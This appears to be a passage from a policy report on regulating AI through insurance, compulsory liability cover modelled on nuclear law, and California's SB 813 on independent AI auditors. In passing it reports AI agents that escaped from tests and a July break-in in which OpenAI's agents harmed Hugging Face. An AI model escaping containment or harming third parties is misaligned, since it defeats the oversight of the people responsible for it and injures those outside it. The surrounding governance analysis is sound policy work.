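CSIS argues that insurance has become the most important de facto regulator of AI use in the United States and is "regulating by withdrawal". Business customers routinely refuse suppliers who can't prove they have insurance, so for many companies an uninsurable activity is effectively forbidden. In CSIS's example, the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil in 2012. Most major oil ports required that insurance, so Iran's exports fell sharply.

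The tanker comparison probably overstates the effect of AI exclusions. The tankers lost cover that they had to show before they could unload, whereas a furniture maker with an AI exclusion still has a general liability policy to show its customers. It can keep using the agent and pay for the mistakes itself, and it most likely would if the agent made only an occasional $4,800 error. For a hospital or a bank, one uninsured claim could be large enough to make it stop using the agent.

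Trout and colleagues, by contrast, want insurance to encourage the use of agents. They call it an "enabler" of new technology and hope that by 2030 policies will pay billions of dollars per company, giving businesses the confidence to use agents widely. They cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders admitted slowing AI projects for fear of errors, and another in which over 90% wanted insurance designed for generative AI. AIUC estimates that $200 billion of American economic output over ten years depends on insurers doing their part. This figure is very rough, because AIUC adjusted one input to an International Monetary Fund estimate without access to the full model. CSIS also wants wider adoption and objects to exclusions because they slow it.

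So far neither effect is easy to see. Exclusions don't seem to have slowed large companies, since the McKinsey survey published in August found more of them scaling up agents than a year earlier. It found no increase among smaller organisations. One law firm cited by PYMNTS thinks smaller firms are the most exposed to exclusions because they often lack specialised cover, but they may also have had less money for agents or less use for them. Most exclusions had barely taken effect by August. The new policies can't explain much of the growth either, if over 90% of insurers' exposure was still silent in March. The older policies may have done more to encourage adoption than the new ones, because companies could use agents without paying a higher premium. As insurers add exclusions to policies that were silent on AI, companies will have to bear more of the losses from their agents' mistakes,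 which gives them the same limited reason to prefer tools as user liability does.

There seems to be no published example of an insurer charging less for a tool than for an agent. Beazley takes a step in that direction by asking customers how they govern AI before it will cover them. Cyber insurers already give discounts of up to 25% for good security. A 25% discount on the $14,500 premium would save the company $3,625, slightly less than the $4,000 cost of having a person approve 3,000 payments. Afroze proposes something closer to a tool-only rule. Companies in an industry would pool their AI risks, as shipowners have done since 1855, and the pool could require members to keep people involved in high-impact decisions. But she would make membership compulsory for large users of AI.

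For supporters of d/acc, one clear advantage of the voluntary market is that a developer turned away by AIUC can try Armilla or Munich Re, or go without insurance. That could change if insurers cooperate as Trout and colleagues recommend. They want reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, to encourage common standards, possibly as a minimum requirement for cover. They also expect such standards to set thresholds below which every underwriter would consider an agent uninsurable. Their model is Underwriters Laboratories, which American insurers founded in 1894 to test electrical equipment. No law required its mark at first, but retailers and insurers came to expect it, and building codes later required such a laboratory's approval for some products.

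## Compulsory insurance: the nuclear precedent and the proposal for AI developers

Underwriters Laboratories took decades to become hard to avoid. A legislature can speed up this process by making insurance compulsory, as nearly every American state does for car owners. An AI developer that disliked an insurer's terms could then no longer go uninsured, so insurers would gain some of a regulator's power over it. The United States has required reactor operators to carry liability insurance since 1957. Gabriel Weil, who proposed the near-miss damages, wants a similar rule for the companies that build the most advanced AI.

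### How an insurer can act as a regulator

An insurer can set prices and conditions, inspect customers, turn some away, make a customer pay the first part of any loss, and refuse a claim if the customer broke the terms. Some insurers also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws.

Insurers have a financial reason to prevent accidents, because each one they prevent after selling a policy saves them a claim. They may also gain from precautions that a customer would not take alone. Trout (2026), *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the houses next door. The owner earns nothing from the neighbours' safety, but a company that insures the whole street saves on claims.

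The usual objection to compulsory insurance is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concludes that insurance reduces harm only if customers were already taking too little care and the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Developers that can't pay for the damage they might do are an obvious example of customers who take too little care.

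Suppose a developer has $200 million in assets, and its agents have a 1-in-200 chance each year of causing $2 billion of damage. Better safeguards would halve that chance and cost $4 million a year. The developer's decision to adopt them depends on whether it has insurance and how the insurer sets the premium. The figures leave out the insurer's costs and profit.

| | No insurance | $2 billion of cover, priced by risk | $2 billion of cover, priced by revenue |
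|---|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly cost without the safeguards | $1 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected yearly cost with them | $0.5 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| Saving | $0.5 million | $5 million | Nothing |
| Does the developer pay $4 million for them? | No | Yes | No |

The safeguards prevent $5 million of expected damage a year, so they are worth buying. A judgment-proof developer without insurance ignores most of that saving, but an insurer that prices by risk passes all of it on to the developer through lower premiums. If the insurer bases premiums only on revenue, the developer has even less reason to take care than it had without insurance, although victims can at least collect their $2 billion.

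To price by risk, an insurer has to be able to tell careful developers from careless ones. Insurers normally learn this from past claims, and a new technology has few. Competition between insurers adds to the difficulty. A developer that dislikes a strict inspection can go to a rival that asks fewer questions, and an insurer that pays to teach a customer to be safer can lose that customer to a rival that didn't pay for the training and can charge a lower premium.

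Liability insurers can also reduce claims more cheaply by making customers harder to sue. Trout considers this the worst way regulation by insurance can fail. He favours strict liability partly because hiding evidence of carelessness helps much less when the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness.

### The Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s the American government wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations, but a single accident could have bankrupted them and insurers offered no cover. Congress wanted to guarantee money for victims and remove an obstacle to private investment, according to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021). The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 did both by requiring financial cover and limiting the total damages the industry could owe.

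The NRC, which licenses reactors, gives the current amounts in the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025).

| Source of money | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary insurance | Private insurers, under a policy that the operator buys for each site | $500 million |
| Shared layer | All the operators, after an accident at any reactor | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion from 95 reactors |
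| Surcharge | The same operators, if a court finds that claims may exceed the first two amounts | Up to about $7.9 million more per reactor, or about $750 million in all |
| Anything more | Congress decides whether to provide further relief | No fixed amount |

The three fixed amounts total about $16.3 billion. The NRC must adjust the amount operators may owe every few years to keep up with inflation. Congress has extended the Act to the end of 2065.

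Operators pay nothing into the shared layer until an accident happens. The Congressional Research Service (2025) calls it a self-insurance system and notes that operators owe an equal share for each large reactor. Suppose an accident at a plant with one reactor causes $10 billion of damage. Insurers pay the first $500 million, and the operators of the 95 reactors split the other $9.5 billion, which is $100 million per reactor. The operator that caused the accident pays the victims no more than any other operator does. Weil likes this arrangement because it gives each company a reason to care how safely its rivals work. But it also gives each operator less reason to be careful than if it had to pay the whole $9.5 billion itself.

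The cap weakens the incentive further. After a $100 billion accident, victims would be about $84 billion short unless Congress stepped in, and an operator deciding how much to spend on safety can ignore that part of the loss. Trout thinks a limit does little harm if it is high enough, since companies probably wouldn't take many more precautions once the potential damage passes a certain level, but nobody knows where that level is.

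The largest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, when private insurers had $140 million available. They advanced living expenses to families who left the area, reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages, and settled a lawsuit over economic losses. By the time the litigation ended in 2003, insurers had paid about $71 million, so the operators owed nothing under the shared layer.

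### What the insurers inspected

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of ordinary insurance companies, is the only group that sells liability insurance for American reactors. It has nuclear engineers on its permanent staff. According to ANI's *Engineering for Safety*, they look for risks while a plant is being designed, built and run, visit the site, and recommend ways to make an accident less likely or less damaging. Their inspections also produce an "engineering rating factor" that raises or lowers the plant's premium. The average annual premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025.

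Operators must insure separately against damage to the plant itself. After Three Mile Island, the NRC worried that operators might be unable to pay for a clean-up, and it now requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site. The only provider is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by the operators it insures.

Trout writes that serious incidents at nuclear plants have fallen to less than a tenth of their former rate while each plant produces more electricity, "in no small part thanks to insurers". The insurers' contribution is hard to establish because the NRC and the industry's own monitoring body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, were inspecting the same plants, and there was no comparison group of American reactors without insurers.

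There is better evidence that insurers understood the risk. In the 1970s they estimated that a serious accident would happen about once in 400 years of running a reactor, while a government report estimated once in 20,000. With 95 reactors, that means an accident about every four years by the insurers' estimate and every 210 years by the government's. Trout considers the insurers' rate roughly right and the government's far too low. There have been too few accidents to establish the exact rate, but the insurers came closer than the government despite having very little data.

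Reactor operators still needed a licence, and the government required licence holders to have financial cover as well. *Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (Gudgel, 2023) describes a partnership in which the federal government, insurers and power companies together made commercial nuclear power possible. We can therefore learn little from nuclear power about whether compulsory insurance could control a dangerous technology without a licensing agency.

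Compulsory insurance also gave ANI, as well as the government, the power to block a new plant. If ANI refused to insure one, the owner could not buy the required policy elsewhere, because all ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. The closest precedent for compulsory AI insurance therefore combines a government licence with a private monopoly, which is a problem for supporters of d/acc.

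### Boilers, wiring, factories and cars

Insurers have also regulated industries where the government did less. HSB, which now sells AI cover to small businesses, started in the 1860s by insuring and inspecting steam boilers. Weil credits insurers with building the inspection system behind boiler safety.

The fire insurers behind Underwriters Laboratories lost money whenever faulty wiring burned down a building, so they had reason to want strict tests. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, which might tempt the laboratory to be lenient. Weil thinks the arrangement still works because the people who buy an appliance are usually the people it could hurt, so they want a mark they can trust. That pressure would be weaker for AI, which can harm people who aren't its customers, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July.

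In the 1910s American states began requiring employers to pay for workplace injuries without proof of fault. Insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and factory injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Trout calls the laws a remarkable success, though better machinery caused part of the fall.

Car insurance has a mixed record on safety. Insurers paid for crash tests, which made cars safer, but Trout also cites Cohen and Dehejia's 2004 study, which found strong evidence that insurance made drivers less careful. Monitoring drivers seems to help. In a more recent American study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them for a possible discount became 30% safer. These volunteers were already safer than average, so compulsory monitoring might not have the same effect on other drivers.

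Several studies found that pollution insurance reduced catastrophic risks such as leaks from storage tanks, while others found that cover for frequent, minor pollution did little good or made companies more careless. Trout's explanation for the difference is that an insurer can wait for data on small losses but must try to prevent a loss that might ruin it. This is the main reason he expects insurance to be most useful for AI catastrophes.

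### Why cyber insurance disappointed

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, and Josephine Wolff, who teaches cybersecurity policy at the Fletcher School, expect AI insurance to disappoint as cyber insurance did. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security invited experts to discuss how to help the cyber insurance market grow. It hoped that insurers would find out which security measures worked and reward companies for using them, much as fire insurers reward people for installing sprinklers. According to *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff 2025), the market grew but security did not improve as hoped.

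One reason was that insurers relied on questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it encrypted its data even if the encryption was poor. Insurers that asked for a closer look risked annoying customers who could go elsewhere. Most therefore set premiums by revenue and industry, so better security did not lower a customer's premium, as with the developer in the example.

Insurers also failed to learn from claims. Companies kept many attacks secret, and criminals changed their methods, so past attacks were a poor guide to future ones. An unexpected surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 led insurers to double or triple many customers' premiums. The lawyers that insurers provided sometimes discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards a customer had in place, because those records could have helped someone sue the customer. As a result, insurers didn't always know which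 safeguards had been in place, even after paying a claim.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect most of these problems to be worse for AI. A victim of malicious software may never find out that the attacker used an AI model to write it. Experts don't agree on which safeguards work, and few insurers employ people who could check them. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for harms that are frequent and public, such as crashes of self-driving cars. For other harms, they want regulators to require incident reports, tests and audits rather than wait for insurers to collect the information.

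Trout agrees that insurers can fail in these ways, but says cyber insurers have started to do better. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously, and they have agreed on some basic requirements, such as multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also gives nervous insurers some of the credit for making it standard. Trout adds that AI has one advantage over nuclear power in 1957, because testers can attack a live AI system cheaply to see how it fails.

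His other evidence is weaker. In 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of what they collected in premiums. But Schwarcz and Wolff accept that crude prices can keep insurers solvent. They doubt that such prices make customers safer, and a low payout rate doesn't show that they do.

Trout is more persuasive when he argues that even crude prices discourage excessive activity. In the example, the developer pays a revenue-based premium of $10 million a year instead of risking an average loss of $1 million. If its premium rises as it sells more agents, it has a reason to sell fewer. This would help the tool-only norm only if the premium rose faster for agents than for tools. An insurer that looked at revenue alone would charge a company selling invoice readers as much as a company with the same revenue selling office agents.

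Insuring AI developers may resemble insuring nuclear reactors more than insuring companies against hackers, because there are few customers and each policy is large enough to justify sending engineers to inspect the customer. But a reactor keeps much the same design for decades, while a developer may replace its best model within months, and most of the people who could judge that model work for developers.

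### Weil's proposal

Weil's July 2026 proposal would require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum cover, which could vary with the circumstances, and check that insurers were solvent and followed normal rules of conduct. Insurers, not the government, would judge whether a model was safe, using their own specialists or outside testers, and could write safety rules into their contracts. Like Trout and colleagues, Weil trusts insurers' judgement because their own money is at stake, so he prefers them to independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government designates to assess AI.

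Each policy would last a year and cover the developer as a whole. Minor updates to a model would fall under the existing policy, but bigger changes would trigger a new assessment. Weil's examples are a new frontier training run, abilities beyond those the insurer evaluated, and publishing the weights of a model previously available only through the developer's own service. Publishing the weights would probably raise the premium, since a developer can't monitor or withdraw a model that anyone can download. Buterin, who worries that developer liability will push companies to close their models, would have the same objection here.

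Weil argues that insurers can cover AI developers despite having little data, since they insured satellites and reactors before any had failed. They need only a price at which they are willing to sell coverage. They could base it on the computation used in training, the results of safety tests and how widely the developer offers the model, and charge more if the system was hard to evaluate. Weil calls this surcharge "a tax on opacity and misalignment", because developers could reduce it most quickly by letting testers see more.

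A developer that couldn't afford the premium would have to slow down or change what it was doing. Weil regards that as a success because it would steer the company away from work whose risks outweigh its benefits. This argument depends on accurate pricing. If insurers charged by size or computing power, a careful new company might have to give up while a richer, careless rival easily paid the same rate. Trout also warns that a badly designed mandate could protect wealthy companies from competition.

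Compulsory cover also needs clear liability. In an earlier comment in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) say that insurance probably won't work without liability, because the insurer pays only what the developer owes. Hugging Face's losses would add little to OpenAI's premium if Hugging Face could not win a case against OpenAI, however much cover the law required.

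### The losses that no insurer can cover

Suppose the law required $2 billion of cover from the developer in the earlier example, whose agents had a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The insurer would owe at most $2 billion, so its expected payment would be $2 million a year, and the premium would reflect only 1/500 of the expected damage.

Weil accepts this and limits his proposal to what he calls the "insurable layer", the losses that private capital can pay for. He concedes that an insurer has no more at stake in an extreme catastrophe than a paid auditor does. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight of the worst dangers.

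He also argues that precautions against ordinary losses, such as stronger containment and closer monitoring of agents, would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. The July break-in supports this argument, since better containment would probably have stopped it. But insurance, like near-miss damages, would do little about a danger that caused no smaller losses first.

Other proposals aim to raise more money for extreme losses or to price them better. Weil suggests that all frontier developers could share the cost of a catastrophe caused by one of them, as reactor operators would. A proposal in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, is modeled on the state associations through which insurers cover claims against a failed competitor. Governments could also share the largest losses, as the United States does for terrorism under a law that limits total payments to $100 billion a year. *Making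 Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes making the government the insurer of last resort and charging each developer a compulsory fee based on its risk. The government would estimate that risk by surveying experts, including some at the developers. To encourage honest answers to questions that nobody can check, it would reward the experts using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which gives a high score to answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. Developers would pay in advance for dangers above the private limit, while reactor operators pay nothing for damage above their cap. But a government that could set a fee high enough to stop a project would also have much of the power that d/acc is meant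 to keep from central authorities.

### Trout's conditions

Trout doesn't think that simply requiring insurance would work. He compares a mandate that he expects to achieve little with one that he recommends.

| | Weak mandate | Recommended mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs cover | Many developers and companies that use their models | A few developers at the frontier |
| Which harms | Many kinds, mostly small and frequent | Named catastrophes |
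| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may exclude catastrophes | Insurers may not exclude attacks on infrastructure, weapons of mass destruction or widespread failures of agents |
| Who may provide it | Any insurer, including the developer's own subsidiary | Independent insurers with a high financial rating |

The rule on subsidiaries matters because large companies often own an insurer, called a captive, that covers only its parent. Google and Microsoft already have captives. A captive would formally satisfy the law but is unlikely to refuse to cover its owner or to raise its owner's premium sharply.

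The cover Trout recommends isn't for sale today. Insurers told him they might charge 6–10% of the limit for a policy of a few hundred million dollars, and he expects almost no offers much above $500 million. At those rates, $500 million of cover would cost $30–50 million a year, while a reactor operator pays $1.1 million for the same amount. The largest AI companies could easily afford the higher price, but someone would have to create an insurer willing to sell the cover.

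Trout would first encourage the developers to form a mutual, which could borrow engineers from its members and return any surplus to them. If they refused, the government could threaten to make the insurance industry set up a joint pool, as it did for nuclear power. Trout expects either body to have a monopoly and sees that as an advantage, because a monopoly keeps the benefit of its own safety research and can't lose customers to a competitor that scrutinizes them less.

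For supporters of d/acc, the monopoly is the greatest problem with the plan. Trout says that American competition law would stop a mutual from arbitrarily excluding an AI company. But the mutual could still charge a newcomer more than it could pay, and its owners would be the newcomer's competitors. Weil relies instead on competition between insurers, so a rejected developer could go elsewhere. But Schwarcz and Wolff attribute the superficial questionnaires in cyber insurance partly to competition. A stricter insurer's refusal matters more, but a developer that can easily find another insurer has less reason to accept strict terms.

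Neither mandate is designed to make developers build tools rather than agents. Weil would base premiums on training compute, test results and the scale of a release, which might be the same for a tool and an agent. Trout's mandate comes slightly closer. It covers catastrophes from the widespread use of agents, so an insurer would have to consider how independently a developer's agents act, and a developer that sold only tools could reasonably ask for a lower premium. But Trout would exempt smaller companies that build office agents on someone else's model, and his plan doesn't require a person to approve each step. Similarly, nuclear insurers pressed operators to run reactors more safely, while the cap on liability made reactors easier to finance.

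### Legislation

No bill that Weil cites would require such insurance. The closest is the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. It would make the largest frontier developers hire licensed IVOs to audit how they manage risk and report to federal officials. Weil thinks one amendment could add an insurance requirement. Like the liability bills, it must be reintroduced if it hasn't passed by January.

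## California's SB 813: from liability shield to voluntary verification

California already has a law about independent verification organizations (IVOs), SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it doesn't require anyone to hire one. In the original bill, a private body's certificate would have protected developers from most lawsuits. Over the next year and a half, legislators removed this protection, then a planned state commission and the safety standards it was supposed to write. Several people who followed the bill still expect audits to become compulsory.

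### Private regulators with public goals

The idea behind the bill comes largely from Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who studies law and AI. In what she calls regulatory markets, a government decides what outcomes it wants, licenses several private regulators to achieve them, and requires developers to buy oversight from one of these regulators. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a similar scheme, "private governance", which he compares to bank supervision. The non-profit Fathom turned Ball's version into a model bill. Weil, who would rather give the job to insurers, summarises the reasoning that legislators and agencies understand advanced AI less well than the companies building it and that any technical rules they write will soon be out of date, while private assessors are closer to the technology and competition should make them improve their methods.

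Suppose a state wanted at most one in a million payments made by office agents to go to a fraudster. One private regulator might require a filter that checks every invoice for fraud. Another might require a person to confirm each new account number. If both methods met the target, the developer could pick either regulator, and would probably pick the one that let the agent work without human confirmation. A regulatory market is therefore a poor way to preserve human control for its own sake, unless the government makes human control one of the required outcomes.

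### The certificate as a shield

SB 813 started in February 2025 as a bill on how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records. A month later its author, the Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the text with Fathom's proposal. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025), the attorney general would have designated one or more private certifiers, then called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, for three years at a time. Each applicant would submit a plan for auditing developers, collecting incident reports and protecting whistleblowers. The attorney general would judge the plan but could not change it.

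A certificate would give developers an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even if everything the victim alleges is true. Suppose the furniture maker's agent overheats a timber kiln and the fire spreads to a neighbour's workshop. If the agent was certified when the fire started, the neighbour's claim against the developer would fail, even with proof that the developer had ignored reports of the agent misreading the temperature. The only exception was intentional misconduct.

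In *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee called this "near total immunity" and pointed out that it protected everyone who used the certified system as well as its developer. A taxi company could notice serious faults in its self-driving software, send the cars out anyway, and owe nothing to the family of a pedestrian one of them killed. The company would have a reason not to look for faults, since knowing about them might make its conduct seem intentional.

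The invented figures below show why a strong shield attracts developers but weakens their incentive to be safe afterwards. The agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $50 million fire, for which a court would hold the developer liable. An audit costs $200,000 a year. In the second column, an audit is only evidence of care, and it persuades the jury in one of every five cases the developer would otherwise lose.

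| | Certificate is a complete defence | Audit is only evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damages without an audit | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected damages with one | Nothing | $400,000 |
| Gain from the audit after paying for it | $300,000 | A loss of $100,000 |
| What an audited developer saves by halving the risk | Nothing | $200,000 |

A developer would buy a certificate that gave it a complete defence, but it would then have no financial reason to fix the temperature reading unless the certifier insisted. If an audit counts only as evidence, the developer still has a reason to fix the fault, but not enough reason to pay for the audit.

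Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier and told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations had the expertise to certify companies. Among the bill's opponents, consumer lawyers and children's advocates attacked the liability shield, while the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that the criteria were vague and that the industry was excluded from the certifying bodies. The free-market Reason Foundation was friendlier in *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, but warned lawmakers against deciding too early who should certify companies.

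### A year of amendments

McNerney gave up the complete defence at the committee's hearing in April 2025. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the replacement, a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could rebut with evidence. Only developers would benefit, and the presumption would probably help them little in an ordinary negligence case, where the victim must prove carelessness anyway.

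By January 2026 the list of the bill's provisions no longer included even the presumption, though a cost estimate attached to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) still mentioned it. A new state commission would now designate the certifiers, renamed IVOs, which could certify an AI system or withdraw its certificate. TechNet objected that the scheme "lacks clear incentives", a fair point because developers had lost their reward for joining. Fathom compared IVOs with the private board that writes American accounting rules and with LEED, a voluntary certificate for green buildings.

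In June the commission became responsible for writing two sets of standards. The minimum standards would test whether a system met California law, and the advanced ones would identify systems that went well beyond it. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven commissioners could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field AI affects. It also asked whether the standards would be only advice or "de facto regulatory benchmarks". At a hearing on 1 July, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), McNerney accepted a new clause on what an audit would mean in court. The clause remained in the act.

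The bill was still pending at the end of July, when Weil wrote that it had failed, but it no longer contained the shield he described. On 24 August its supporters dropped the commission and both sets of standards, according to a letter from the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI. Six days later the Senate approved the final text 37 to 0.

| Version | Who chooses the assessors | What an assessment does for a developer in court |
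|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Defeats claims for injury and property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Attorney general | Creates a presumption of reasonable care that evidence can overcome |
| January 2026 | State commission | No stated effect |
| July 2026 | State agency, using the commission's criteria | Counts as evidence, but doesn't decide the case |
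| Act of September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Counts as evidence, but doesn't decide the case |

### What the act does

The act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), consists mostly of instructions to the Government Operations Agency. The agency must decide what an auditor has to show to become an IVO, publish the criteria, and set out how it will suspend or remove an IVO that falls short. It must also convene working groups, including safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to identify suitable standards. California will not write those standards itself or endorse any AI system.

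The act does not require a company to hire an IVO or undergo an audit "as a condition of developing, deploying, or operating an AI system", and failing to follow a standard does not by itself create liability. But if someone sues over harm caused by AI, the defendant's audit to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) suggests that courts may count an audit in the defendant's favour, though it calls the exact meaning unclear. An audit could also hurt the defendant, because a companion law, AB 1405, requires auditors to record the faults they find and how the company should fix them. If an auditor had reported that the kiln agent misread temperatures and the developer had done nothing, the neighbour's lawyer would want to show the jury that report.

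The clause may matter most to a developer that has no audit. The Business Software Alliance feared that companies would buy audits defensively, making them "a de facto expectation". A lawyer might, for example, ask a jury why a developer had skipped an audit that its three main rivals had bought. The group asked the legislature to add that the lack of an audit could not by itself establish negligence, but the legislature did not include this in the final act. The act rules out liability based solely on failure to follow a standard, but a plaintiff could still offer the missing audit as one piece of evidence among several.

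### From voluntary to expected

California legislators had tried before to require independent AI audits. Early versions of two 2025 laws, SB 53 on the most advanced models and another on companion chatbots, included the requirement, but the final versions did not. Business groups argued in a letter about AB 1405 that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, with no agreed procedures or rules of conduct. The Assembly committee's staff concluded that the main obstacle to mandatory audits was the lack of a framework for deciding who could perform them and to what standard.

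SB 813 and AB 1405 supply much of that framework. AB 1405 is the stricter of the two. From January 2029, anyone who offers or conducts an audit needed for compliance with state law must register with the agency. This requirement is close to a licence, which companies that build AI do not need. Newsom signed SB 1119 the next day, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). It requires operators of companion chatbots to get independent audits of child safety.

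Others expect the same to happen elsewhere. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits". Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, predicted in MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". OpenAI said it would prefer compulsory federal assessments but called California's laws a step in the right direction, though its trade group had opposed SB 813 two weeks earlier.

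On 18 September, as public alarm grew about agents that had escaped from tests, Newsom ordered the agency to publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months before the act's deadline. He also appointed four experts, including Hadfield, to suggest stronger laws. The ideas he asked for included an emergency shutdown for advanced models, and CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) notes that he had vetoed a similar requirement in SB 1047 two years earlier.

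On 18 November, the panel recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and make them undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). It also recommended that the state be able to order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency. This is much closer to Hadfield's original idea than SB 813 is, because a regulatory market requires developers to buy oversight. Legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* identifies Xavier Becerra as California's governor-elect.

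Compulsory testing would work like a licence if the law required developers to pass before releasing a model. If the tester only published a report, a developer with a bad result could accept the embarrassment and release the model anyway. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has asked for the stricter version. In an essay in June, he compared advanced models to aircraft and argued that the authorities should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail independent tests.

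### Connecticut, Illinois and Congress

Other legislatures have chosen different combinations of compulsion and reward.

| Scheme | Who must use an assessor | What the assessment does |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | Nobody | Counts as evidence in a lawsuit |
| Connecticut's pilot, in a law enacted in spring 2026 | Nobody | Helps a certified company in court without fully protecting it |
| Illinois, SB 315, passed in May 2026 | Developers of large models with annual revenue above $500 million | Tells state officials whether the company has complied with the law |
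| FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026 | The largest frontier developers | Tells federal officials how the company manages risk |

Connecticut has stayed closest to Fathom's original bargain. Its consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs, so a developer refused by one would have at most four others to try. Ohio legislators have also proposed an IVO law, and Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea.

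The Illinois bill requires an audit every year and offers no reward for it. The auditor may see any material reasonably necessary for the job. Its report must explain whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe important departures and assess the company's internal controls. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can read the whole report, while the public gets a summary. But the law would largely hold developers to safety frameworks they wrote themselves. A company whose framework allowed agents to act alone for days could pass, provided it followed its own precautions. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, and in early July Governor JB Pritzker said he intended to sign it.

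The FRONTIER Act grew out of a discussion draft that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released in June. Under the draft, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs and could suspend or revoke their licences. Large developers would have to hire an IVO to check them twice a year, and would have to show it unredacted documents. The Center could refer problems to the attorney general. Newsom was still complaining that Washington had no such rules when he presented his panel's recommendations in November.

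### Who pays the assessor?

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage-backed bonds chose and paid the agencies that rated the bonds. An agency that gave a low rating could lose the next deal to a competitor, and many top-rated bonds turned out to be nearly worthless. Weil expects the same problem with IVOs, because a developer that picks and pays its own assessor will look for a lenient one. Competition, which is supposed to improve the assessors' methods, would then lower their standards. This is his main reason for preferring insurers.

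The act has some protection against this. An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses, but only at reasonable market rates, and neither the fee nor its size may depend on the result. The agency must also consider whether an IVO is free from the assessed company's control, and must consider a serious conflict of interest as a ground for suspending or removing one. AB 1405 adds rules for auditors generally. They can't review their own earlier work or assign anyone to an audit who, within the past 12 months, had important responsibilities at the company for the matter under audit.

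These rules would stop the crudest kind of pressure, which is withholding an IVO's fee after a bad result. But a dissatisfied developer could still hire another IVO the next year. An IVO with five developers paying equal fees would then lose a fifth of its income. The act doesn't limit how often a developer can change IVOs. It also doesn't stop a company from commissioning three audits and showing a jury only the most favorable one, although the victim's lawyers could demand the other two.

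A lenient IVO would also be hard to spot. The 2025 text would have required certifiers to report each year on their combined results, the repairs they had requested and whether developers had made them. IVOs must now report on their methods, funding and governance changes, but not their findings, so the public might never learn from these reports whether an IVO had found a problem.

The agency could watch the IVOs more closely, but Weil argues that officials would need much the same expertise as the assessors to tell a strict assessment of an advanced model from a lenient one. If the state had such people, it would have less reason to leave the work to private companies. This is a serious objection, but it doesn't rule out every kind of supervision. For example, an official could notice that an IVO gets 90% of its income from one developer without understanding the models it assesses.

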